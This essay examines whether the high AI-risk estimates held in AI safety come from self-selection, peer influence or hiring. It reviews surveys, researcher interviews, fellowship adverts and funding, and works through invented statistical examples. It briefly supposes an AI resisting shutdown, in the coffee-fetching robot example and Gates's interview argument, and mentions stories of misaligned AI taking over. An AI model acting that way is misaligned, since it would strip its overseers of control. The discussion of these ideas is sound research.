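Many of the experts didn't know the field's basic ideas. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. Only 21% of the experts knew this concept well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives that figure as the share who had "heard of" it. In the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining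 16% knew a little about it.

Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI risk have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. The same problem arises with education and liberalism, since liberals may be keener to study. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports a similar link in a larger 2022 survey, where researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were more concerned, but this doesn't show which came first either.

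The correlation could also come largely from the few safety researchers, who are worried and know the vocabulary because they use it at work. Suppose they make up 9% of the sample and score 2 points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale, and that familiarity has a standard deviation of 1.3. These familiarity figures are invented, but the others come from the survey. Even if familiarity and concern were completely unrelated among everyone else, the correlation in the whole sample would be:

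> 0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) = about −0.18

Safety researchers scored 1.7 points lower than the others on how overstated they think the risks are, and the standard deviation of those answers was 1.19. The survey is therefore weak evidence that learning the concepts would make an ordinary machine-learning researcher more worried.

Field also tested this more directly by randomly assigning each expert one of four short readings and asking about their beliefs before and after. Three of the readings were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Each reading also took less than five minutes,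 so the result is weak evidence about how a year in the field might change someone's beliefs.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Longer conversations seem to have had more effect. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences, and the other five were recommended.

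Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates illustrated this with an AI chief executive whose owner wants it to maximise profit without exploiting people. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

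At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called the first argument valid, including 30 who had never heard of AI alignment. People evidently don't need to know the field to find its central argument convincing. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument.

Five to six months later, 86 of the researchers received a follow-up email that asked, among other things, whether their transcripts could be shared. The other 11 didn't get one because they had already agreed to this. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

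Only four people failed to reply, so dropouts can't have distorted the follow-up much. Even if all 15 people without an answer are counted as unaffected, 43% of the original 97 reported a lasting effect. More people were lost at the invitation stage. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced the bias towards people who already cared about it, but Gates says the response rate was very low and that this favoured friendly people. They may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that the conversation mattered.

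The follow-up didn't ask how beliefs had changed, so some of the 42 may have become more sceptical. Researchers who had not called the first argument valid were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had. The follow-up also had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed.

The interviews provide even less evidence that persuasion leads people into the field. Thirteen researchers said they might be interested in alignment research, but none of them was among the 12 who later did something new at work. Nobody who thought AGI would never happen expressed interest. We would expect this if people choose whether to enter the field based on their beliefs about risk, but the interviewer also tended not to ask sceptics about working on alignment, to avoid frustrating them.

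### An audience that was already worried

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the beliefs of people at a Harvard book talk before and after they heard the case for AI risk. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

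Before Soares's talk, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%. Afterwards it was 56.9%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. Some of the gap may be because the Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and because AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Still, the audience's average was about 34 points above the researchers' before the talk, and the talk added only about 6. A programme that recruited from this audience would have got worried applicants even if Soares had persuaded nobody.

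The talk mainly affected newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. If newcomers to AI safety react the same way, their first contact with the arguments may change their beliefs about risk more than later years in the field do. But people answered immediately after hearing an advocate, and the study didn't check whether the change lasted.

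Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people already knew and how worried they were before the talk. This may not contradict Field's result, because the book's title probably attracted people who were already concerned, including some who knew little about the arguments. Unconcerned people who knew little had less reason to come, and their absence could hide a link that exists among the wider public.

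### Studying only those who stayed

Studies of people already in the field have the same problem more severely, because they leave out people the arguments never convinced. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. According to the write-up, everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

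Even so, they disagreed about a lot. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story that a misaligned AI would take over, while two explicitly rejected it. Some thought the movement was too insular or lacked independent thought. So people can share a concern about AI without agreeing on what the danger is, but we can't tell from these interviews how their concern began.

The same is true of a February 2026 survey at a small event for leaders in existential-risk work. Among the 59 whose answers were published, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people become AI safety leaders partly because they are concerned about AI.

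Colleagues could also strengthen people's beliefs after they join. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that members would come to think alike. This makes socialisation plausible, but observing the community doesn't show what its members believed before they joined.

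Gatekeepers may also select for some beliefs. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the application measured how closely each applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, as one sign of whether they were working on AI safety for the right reasons. In a later summary, MATS says that screening with this score is effective and takes little effort.

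The ranking doesn't directly test how likely applicants think the risks are, because someone could put them in the expected order and still think all of them unlikely. It is also unclear how much the ranking score affected admissions. The formula MATS used to choose empirical researchers for the final stage counted research skills, technical skills and soft skills, but not the risk ranking. If reviewers did rely on it, the new fellows would have agreed about the risks more than applicants as a whole did, even before the programme taught them anything.

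### The missing before-and-after study

The table shows how close each of the main sources comes to measuring what people believed before they entered.

| Source | Who took part | Earlier beliefs | Same people asked again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio survey (Berg and colleagues) | Alignment researchers | Not asked | No |
| Eight career stories (Bergal) | People in the field | Recalled years later | No |
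| Reading experiment (Field) | Mostly AI experts outside the field | Measured before the reading | Yes, straight afterwards |
| 97 interviews (Gates) | Almost all AI researchers outside the field | Discussed in the interview | Yes, after 5 to 6 months |
| Harvard talk (Kestin and Soares) | Members of the public | Measured before the talk | Yes, the same evening |

Of these sources, only the career stories describe what people in AI safety believed before they joined, and they rely on memory. Three other sources recorded people's beliefs at the time but didn't track who later joined the field.

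Better data may exist in private. Someone involved in running Alignment Jams, which are short AI safety hackathons, commented on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* and offered to share surveys of participants' attitudes before and after two of the events. The same person had also asked 70 people which arguments about AI risk had convinced them. The hackathon surveys would cover only a short period, and many participants may never have worked in the field.

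MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni in 2025 about their jobs, publications, funding and what they had gained from the programme, but not about their earlier beliefs. Its large pool of applicants would allow a proper test. Researchers could ask all of them for their risk estimates when they apply and again a year or two later, whether or not they got in. The first answers would show what people believed before the fellowship, and comparing the answers of successful applicants with the rest would show whether it selected for concern. Comparing how estimates later changed among people who narrowly got in and people who narrowly missed out would help show what effect the fellowship had, much as the exam studies did for police officers. The survey would have to be confidential and separate from the application, because applicants might otherwise exaggerate their concern to improve their chances.

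## Which findings carry over to AI safety?

No published study appears to have applied the research on professors' politics to AI safety. The closest is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. It focuses on that one community, so it can't show whether AI safety recruits people the way other occupations do.

We can still ask what conditions each finding depends on and whether AI safety meets them. The answers in the last column of the table are inferences from partial evidence.

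| Finding in other occupations | What it needs | Does AI safety meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Views precede entry | People can form the view before they meet the field | Partly, and more so for recent entrants |
| Reputation affects who applies | Outsiders link the field with one view | Yes among AI researchers, unknown among students |
| The uncommitted change more | Some entrants arrive undecided | Probably |
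| Fair treatment of applicants can hide deterrence | Some people expect rejection and don't apply, while employers ignore the view | The first half is likely, the second doubtful |
| Sorting is stronger among people who can afford it | Acting on the view costs money or security | During training and in academia, less so at companies |
| Misfits leave | Members who disagree have somewhere else to go | Yes, but nobody has published leavers' beliefs |

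### What outsiders think the field is like

Young people can pick up their politics at home before they know much about any profession, but many people in AI safety got their worry about AI from the field itself. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join. Someone who read him at 17 and took a safety job at 25 was worried about AI before taking the job, but the field had already influenced them. Now that AI risk is in the news, people can form an opinion without reading anyone in the field, so the finding about professors probably fits recent entrants better than early ones.

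The field does have a reputation among other AI researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls a woman whose first question on sitting down was when the intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves itself) would happen. Academics disliked such talk because earlier researchers had promised too much and given AI a bad name.

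Two of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also worried about this reputation. They thought jargon such as "p(doom)", someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, puts newcomers off and makes the community seem like a cult.

This reputation involves more than beliefs about risk, just as academia seems secular as well as liberal. A machine-learning professor who thinks AI is very dangerous might still avoid a field that looks cultish or careless about evidence. The reputation could therefore keep out some worried people along with the sceptics.

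It may also exaggerate how much members agree. Katja Grace leads research at AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said her organisation's beliefs are "more all over the place than people think". If outsiders overestimate the agreement, sceptics have an extra reason to stay away, just as a conservative student might avoid academia after reading the most lopsided figures about professors.

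The way the field describes itself encourages this impression. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) traces the definition of AI safety as preventing catastrophe to the first uses of the phrase. It quotes the founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, who said they created it foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that this framing may exclude people who are committed to safety but approach it from another angle. Its review of mostly peer-reviewed research found much work on practical problems with current systems.

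*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Almost none were about catastrophic risks. Much of this work would interest someone who had never thought about extinction, so the field's reputation fits its motives better than its daily tasks.

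But a paper's topic doesn't show why someone wrote it. A researcher might study interpretability because she hopes it will expose a deceptive AI, and never mention this in the paper. The count also leaves out research that appears only on forums such as LessWrong, where catastrophe probably comes up more often.

Nobody seems to have asked students what they think AI safety researchers believe. The typing theory of professors lacks the same kind of evidence, but it would be easier to collect in AI safety because potential applicants are mostly in a few technical and policy subjects.

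### Advice, job adverts and grants

Career advice can select for people who believe AI is dangerous without turning anyone away. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes a good candidate by skills, such as programming and a quantitative background, but its case for choosing the career is that AI could pose an existential threat. It links to the best arguments against this and says that if they are right, readers might do more good working on another issue. From its first line, Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* addresses people already "convinced" that AI could make this the most important century.

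This is honest advice, and it would be odd to urge people into a job whose purpose they reject. But it has the same effect that typing has on who becomes a professor, because readers who aren't worried drop out before they apply.

Programs and employers differ in how much commitment to AI safety they require. MATS, a training fellowship, wants people who are committed to alignment, security and governance and "not just a general career in AI", and who are already familiar with models of AI risk. For its own fellowship, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists being "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" as the first sign of a good fit. For a research job on its alignment team, it asked only that applicants have technical experience and "care about the impacts of AI".

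None of these adverts says how likely applicants must think a catastrophe is. A sceptic who wanted the job could also learn the risk models and claim the right motive. The wording therefore probably discourages more people from applying than it helps employers screen out, although interviewers may probe further. Fellowship selection also affects who gets permanent jobs, since over 40% of Anthropic's earlier fellows received full-time offers.

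Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, goes further in *Big Picture AI Safety*. He lists favouring people concerned about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants among the ways the movement seeks power. This is one insider's judgement, without figures, but it fits the wording of the adverts.

Informal hiring can have the same effect even if nobody intends it. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". If researchers mostly know people from the same forums and workshops, hiring acquaintances will bring in people with similar beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also mentions Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

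Funding is more concentrated in AI safety than in academia. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so many organisations depend on donors who are worried about AI. Coefficient Giving alone has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Donors in the same circle pay for much of the training that leads to jobs in the field.

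The number of funders matters because a rejected project needs only one to say yes. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of backing a project that starts from the view that the risks are small:

> Ten funders who decide independently: 1 − 0.7^10 = 97% chance that at least one agrees
>
> Two funders who decide independently: 1 − 0.7^2 = 51%

If the two funders also think alike, the chance falls towards 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a field with few funders can end up with little sceptical work even if no funder is especially hostile to it. By contrast, a conservative scholar rejected by one university can apply to hundreds of others.

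### Who stays away without being rejected

The audit study of graduate programmes suggested that conservatives might be scarce even where gatekeepers treat applicants fairly. The part about scarcity probably carries over to AI safety, because sceptics have several reasons to expect a poor reception there. One researcher's reaction to a survey gives an idea of how this happens. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to answer questions on AI's future, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined, telling Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

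AI Impacts hadn't treated him unfairly, but his views are still missing from the results. People also ignore surveys for more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, has criticised the survey's choice of conferences, but her reason for not responding was that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

The second half, fair treatment, is harder to assume for AI safety, because some employers say openly that motivation counts. An experiment could separate motivation from belief by having reviewers score invented applications. The applicants would all say they want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but would put its probability at 2% in some versions and 30% in others. If the 2% applicants scored lower, the reviewers would be selecting for the estimate itself. No such experiment appears to exist.

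### Changing, affording and leaving

Among American workers who changed jobs, only those who had not registered with a main party moved towards their colleagues' politics. Kestin and Soares similarly found that their Harvard talk mainly affected newcomers. But newcomers aren't the only people who are uncommitted, since someone can know the arguments well and remain undecided. How worried people were before the talk didn't predict who would change.

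Before the talk, only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their estimates. If new entrants to AI safety are equally unsure, colleagues could influence many of them. By contrast, about half of the job changers Chinoy and Koenen studied had already registered with a main party. Colleagues might therefore affect people's beliefs about risk more than their party affiliation, though this is a guess based on one evening's audience.

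Keskintürk suggested that political fit in a job is a luxury people choose when they can afford it. Chinoy and Koenen cite a 2018 experiment by McConnell and colleagues that fits this idea, in which online workers asked for lower wages when an employer shared their politics. The idea carries over to AI safety only if acting on a belief about AI risk requires giving something up.

Working on AI safety at an AI company often doesn't require a pay cut. Anthropic pays its American fellows $3,850 a week, a rate of about $200,000 a year, and 80,000 Hours says that even small nonprofits pay competitive wages. Pay is much lower in academia, where the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer.

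The fellowship also lasts only four months and guarantees no job afterwards. Someone with savings can take that risk more easily than someone who supports a family. The work is also mostly in expensive places such as London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Any effect of wealth is therefore probably strongest among people still in training. High salaries could have the opposite effect later by attracting people who need a good job more than they worry about AI.

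People who stop believing in the danger have other options, because their technical skills are in demand. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The other quarter might include people who became less worried, people who couldn't find a safety job and people who are still studying. Without the alumni's risk estimates, we can learn little from this figure about whether people whose views don't fit the field leave it.

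People who don't fit in can also be the ones more worried about AI risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* recounts that the researchers who founded Anthropic had left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't concerned enough about safety. They changed employers but stayed in the field, so their departure probably made OpenAI's staff less worried on average without changing the average for AI safety as a whole.

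### When the view is a reason for the job

How a chemist votes has almost nothing to do with chemistry, so a department that prefers Democrats may lose better chemists. Concern about AI risk, by contrast, is a main reason to work on reducing it, much as people who study earthquakes tend to think earthquakes matter. We should therefore expect people in AI safety to be more worried about AI risk than the public or other AI researchers are, even if every employer hires without bias.

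Some professors are closer to this position than the chemist is. A sociologist who studies inequality may have chosen the subject because inequality troubles her. But she could hold the same job and think that inequality is harmless or exaggerated, and a university takes no official view on the question. Many AI safety organisations do take an official view, because they exist to prevent a catastrophe.

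Selecting for concern is therefore partly legitimate. Someone who cares about the goal may work harder, choose more useful problems and be less tempted by a better-paid job elsewhere. This argument supports selecting people who think the risk is worth reducing, which is a weaker requirement than thinking catastrophe is likely.

*You Don’t Have to Be an AI Doomer to Support AI Safety* shows how far apart the two can be. Its writer put the chance that AI will doom humanity within 15 years at 2.76%, which made him an optimist by the community's standards, and still supported safety work. He values humanity's survival at no less than $1 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-thousand risk would justify a very large sum:

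> $1 quadrillion × 0.1% = $1 trillion

That sum is worth spending only if it would remove the whole risk. If it would remove a tenth of the risk, the reduction is worth at most $100 billion. Even so, a person with a low estimate of the risk can have a strong reason to join, as long as the stakes seem high enough and the work seems likely to help.

Some people with low estimates of AI risk do work in the field. Nora Belrose, one of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She was more concerned that AI would lock in extreme inequality, which she put at about 5%. Alex Turner, another of the experts, thought the usual story of a misaligned AI seizing power rested on assumptions that no longer hold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the estimates of people concerned about AI range from 2% for the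 computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky, with about 30% for the average person working in alignment. A low estimate therefore doesn't rule someone out, but these examples don't tell us how many such people apply or how employers treat them.

Whether it is reasonable to select for concern also depends on the task. An engineer who builds tests for dangerous behaviour can do the job well whether she puts the risk at 2% or 50%. But a forecaster's job is to estimate that risk, so an organisation that hired only forecasters with high estimates would be choosing its answer in advance, even if it believed it was checking for motivation.

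A summary of Ahmed's research from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". That seems a fair description of the difficulty, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong. Doctors who campaigned against smoking also combined moral conviction with a factual claim, and their claim was right.

### A belief that can move quickly

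Party loyalty is fairly stable, and the professors whom Chin and colleagues followed shifted only slightly over ten years. A risk estimate is a claim about the world, so new evidence can change it much faster. The estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* was 3.38% a year earlier.

Most of that rise came from a change of method. The writer first works out an estimate from his own arguments, then averages it with the much lower estimate of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. He now gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

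> 0.88% + 0.4 × (42.22% − 0.88%) = 17.42%

The estimate based on his own arguments had been 37.5% the year before. If he had kept that number and changed only the method, the result would have been about 15.5%, so new evidence accounted for roughly 2 points of the 14-point rise. Risk estimates can change quickly because someone reconsiders whom to trust, and colleagues might influence that decision as much as events do.

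If beliefs change this fast, people's views on entering the field predict their current views less well than they do in politics. AI researchers outside safety can change their minds too. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, AI researchers now struggle to name concrete tasks that AI won't manage soon. Some expect it to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet seem to live as before. Expecting powerful AI isn't the same as fearing it, but if researchers outside safety also became more afraid, the gap between them and safety researchers would shrink without anyone changing jobs.

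Beliefs about risk could also become more like party loyalties. Field writes that online debate about existential risk has begun to turn tribal. If people come to see their estimate of the risk as part of who they are, the comparison with professors' politics will fit better than it does now.

The field's size also allows its mix of beliefs to change quickly. 80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. Suppose 80% of them thought catastrophe fairly likely, and 600 newcomers arrived, of whom half agreed:

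> (0.8 × 300 + 0.5 × 600) ÷ 900 = 60%

The share would drop by 20 points without anyone leaving or changing their mind. The faculty turns over much more slowly, so its early composition can matter for longer. AI safety does seem to be taking in many new people. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. It is unknown whether the newcomers are less worried than the founders.

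### Company staff and the people who aren't worried

People who work on AI safety at companies that build advanced AI face different pressures from staff at nonprofits. Three of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the safety community was too close to these companies. Safety researchers at the companies may want their employer to reach human-level AI first, and contracts can limit what they say, in some cases for life. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides.

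Companies that sell AI and nonprofits funded by donors worried about it could push their members' stated beliefs in opposite directions. Combining the two groups in one survey might give a moderate average that describes neither. A researcher would need to report them separately, just as a study of professors would need to separate business schools from sociology departments.

Selection also affects the comparison group. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could lower the risk estimates of AI researchers, since someone who thinks the technology may kill everyone has a reason not to build it. The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, are a possible example. According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, they have argued against the view that current trends will probably lead to extinction, and they expect safety research to succeed. They may have founded the company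 because they were already optimistic, or become optimistic because it suits their work.

Suppose 1,000 people could do either safety work or other AI work, and 300 of them are worried about catastrophe.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could do the work | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Choose AI safety | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Choose other AI work | 100 | 480 | 17% |
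| Choose neither | 100 | 200 | 33% |

The odds of being worried are about 12 times as high in AI safety as among everyone who could do the work, but 24 times as high as among people who chose other AI work. Machine-learning researchers are the usual comparison group because surveys can reach them, but selection also partly determines which beliefs are common among them. Using them as a neutral baseline would make AI safety look more unusual than it is.

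The sorting is less tidy in practice, because some people build AI out of fear of how others would build it. Worries about safety helped motivate the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help pace progress because of the risk of losing control of AI (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*).

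## How far should outsiders discount the field's risk estimates?

Different groups of experts give very different estimates of how dangerous AI is. The AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would ever cause a similar outcome at 5%. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, so an outsider who has to take the field's word has a reason to discount its estimates. The right discount depends on two things that nobody has measured well: how strongly people's beliefs affect whether they join the field, and how much its members know that others don't.

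### Selection inside and outside the field

In an online debate about why AI experts gave higher risk estimates than skilled forecasters, one critic argued that people who overestimate the danger are more likely to become AI safety experts. Another participant found this plausible but replied that selection also lowers the forecasters' estimates, because forecasters who come to think the risk is serious may move into AI safety. Some critics add that safety researchers gain pay and status by exaggerating the danger, but AI developers have a similar incentive to play it down, so we can't tell from incentives alone who is wrong.

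Selection also affects whose estimates outsiders hear. Someone who thinks tax policy matters far more than AI will study tax policy, and will probably never estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. If outsiders listen only to people who have thought hard about AI risk, they leave out many who decided it wasn't worth the effort.

Estimates in the news have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from that autumn. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. OpenAI's Marcus Williams reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would tell readers little, because they cover different periods and conditions, and colleagues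 with lower estimates may have attracted less attention.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection could matter. It uses log-odds, a scale that suits small probabilities:

> log-odds = natural logarithm of (probability ÷ (1 − probability))

On this scale, 50% is 0 and 5% is −2.94. A move from 0.1% to 1% is about the same size as a move from 1% to 9%, because both multiply the odds by about ten.

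Suppose the estimates of everyone qualified to work on AI safety follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) in log-odds, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of these people then give an estimate between 1% and 19%. Everyone above 10% joins the field, which is 31% of them, and nobody else does. The average member is 1.14 standard deviations above the centre and the average non-member is 0.51 below it:

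> Members: −2.94 + 1.5 × 1.14 = −1.23, or about 23%
>
> Non-members: −2.94 − 1.5 × 0.51 = −3.71, or about 2.4%

Neither average matches the 5%, although nobody in the example exaggerated or changed their mind. The midpoint of the two percentages is also wrong, at almost 13%. To get back to 5%, an outsider would have to weight each group's log-odds by the group's size, which requires knowing how many qualified people stayed out.

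The two kinds of selection in the online debate needn't be equally strong. The table keeps the same bell curve but changes who joins.

| Who joins | Share of qualified people who join | Members' average | Non-members' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 10%, nobody else | 31% | 23% | 2.4% |
| 5% of those above 10%, nobody else | 1.5% | 23% | 4.9% |
| 20% of those above 10%, 10% of the rest | 13% | 7.3% | 4.7% |

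AI safety is small compared with the number of people who could work in it, so recruiting worried people has probably raised the average risk estimate among its members much more than it has lowered the average among outsiders. This favours the critic, though the reply would be stronger if people also chose other AI work because they weren't worried, as the founders of Mechanize may have done.

In the last row, entry depends only weakly on belief. Worried people join at twice the rate of others, but the members' average is only about two percentage points too high. If selection had the same effect on the safety leaders' 25%, the average among all qualified people would be about 18%. With the strict cut-off in the first two rows, it would be about 6%. A sensible discount could therefore be small or very large, and a different spread of opinion would change both figures.

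Even 5% is the wrong target if members know more than other people. Suppose 30% of qualified people know about a safety test that ought to triple anyone's estimate of the odds of a catastrophe, and the other 70% don't. If everyone learned the result, their average estimate would rise from 5% to about 10%. If the result ought to cut the odds to a third instead, the average would fall to about 2%.

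Safety researchers seem to know AI safety concepts better than other experts do, though Field's survey couldn't show whether that knowledge made them worried. Outsiders who can check the arguments themselves need to discount the risk estimates less, and rejecting an argument because worried people make it would be the genetic fallacy.

### What AI researchers answer

General surveys of AI researchers avoid some of this selection because most respondents don't work on safety. The best known is AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 replies from people who had published at six leading venues. It asked about extinction in several ways, and the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. The version that Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher answers. Quoting the mean instead of the median would therefore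 make AI researchers sound about three times as worried.

Only 15% of those who received the invitation responded, and worried people might have been keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the organisation paid participants. More convincingly, the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that result.

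This check doesn't cover sceptics who refuse to answer, as Thomas Dietterich did. AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined, and on the basis of about a dozen replies it thinks at most 10% had reasons connected with their opinions. Suppose 10% did, all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied:

> Sceptics who declined: 85% × 10% = 8.5% of researchers
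>
> Researchers who put the risk at 5% or more: 50% × 91.5% = about 46%, instead of 50%

The median would therefore hardly change. A dozen replies are too few to show how many sceptics stayed away, but it would take many more sceptics to overturn the result.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Dietterich objected that some questions required people to assume that there would eventually be machines able to outperform humans at every task. In a separate study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

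AI Impacts replies that this happened only once, and that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for most of its respondents. But if a few examples can change some people's answers this much, outsiders shouldn't treat the 5% as a precise measurement.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. They asked what one thing about AI worried the researchers most, rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Misuse, misinformation and jobs were each more common answers, and 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

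These results look much less alarming than those of the AI Impacts survey, but the two are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the answers in the final analysis. On either count, this survey had more room for non-response bias than the AI Impacts survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues criticise.

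AI researchers aren't a neutral group either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Such people might expect powerful AI sooner, which could make them either more worried or more hopeful.

### Groups chosen in other ways

The Forecasting Research Institute chose many of the participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for their forecasting records. The tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants tried to persuade one another.

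For a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because participants were selected for disagreement, the gap doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. Such views are also hard to combine, since averaging the two percentages gives about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%.

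Newer studies have surveyed other groups, but rarely with the same question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. These estimates are not directly comparable with the 5% from AI researchers, because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and many events could cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

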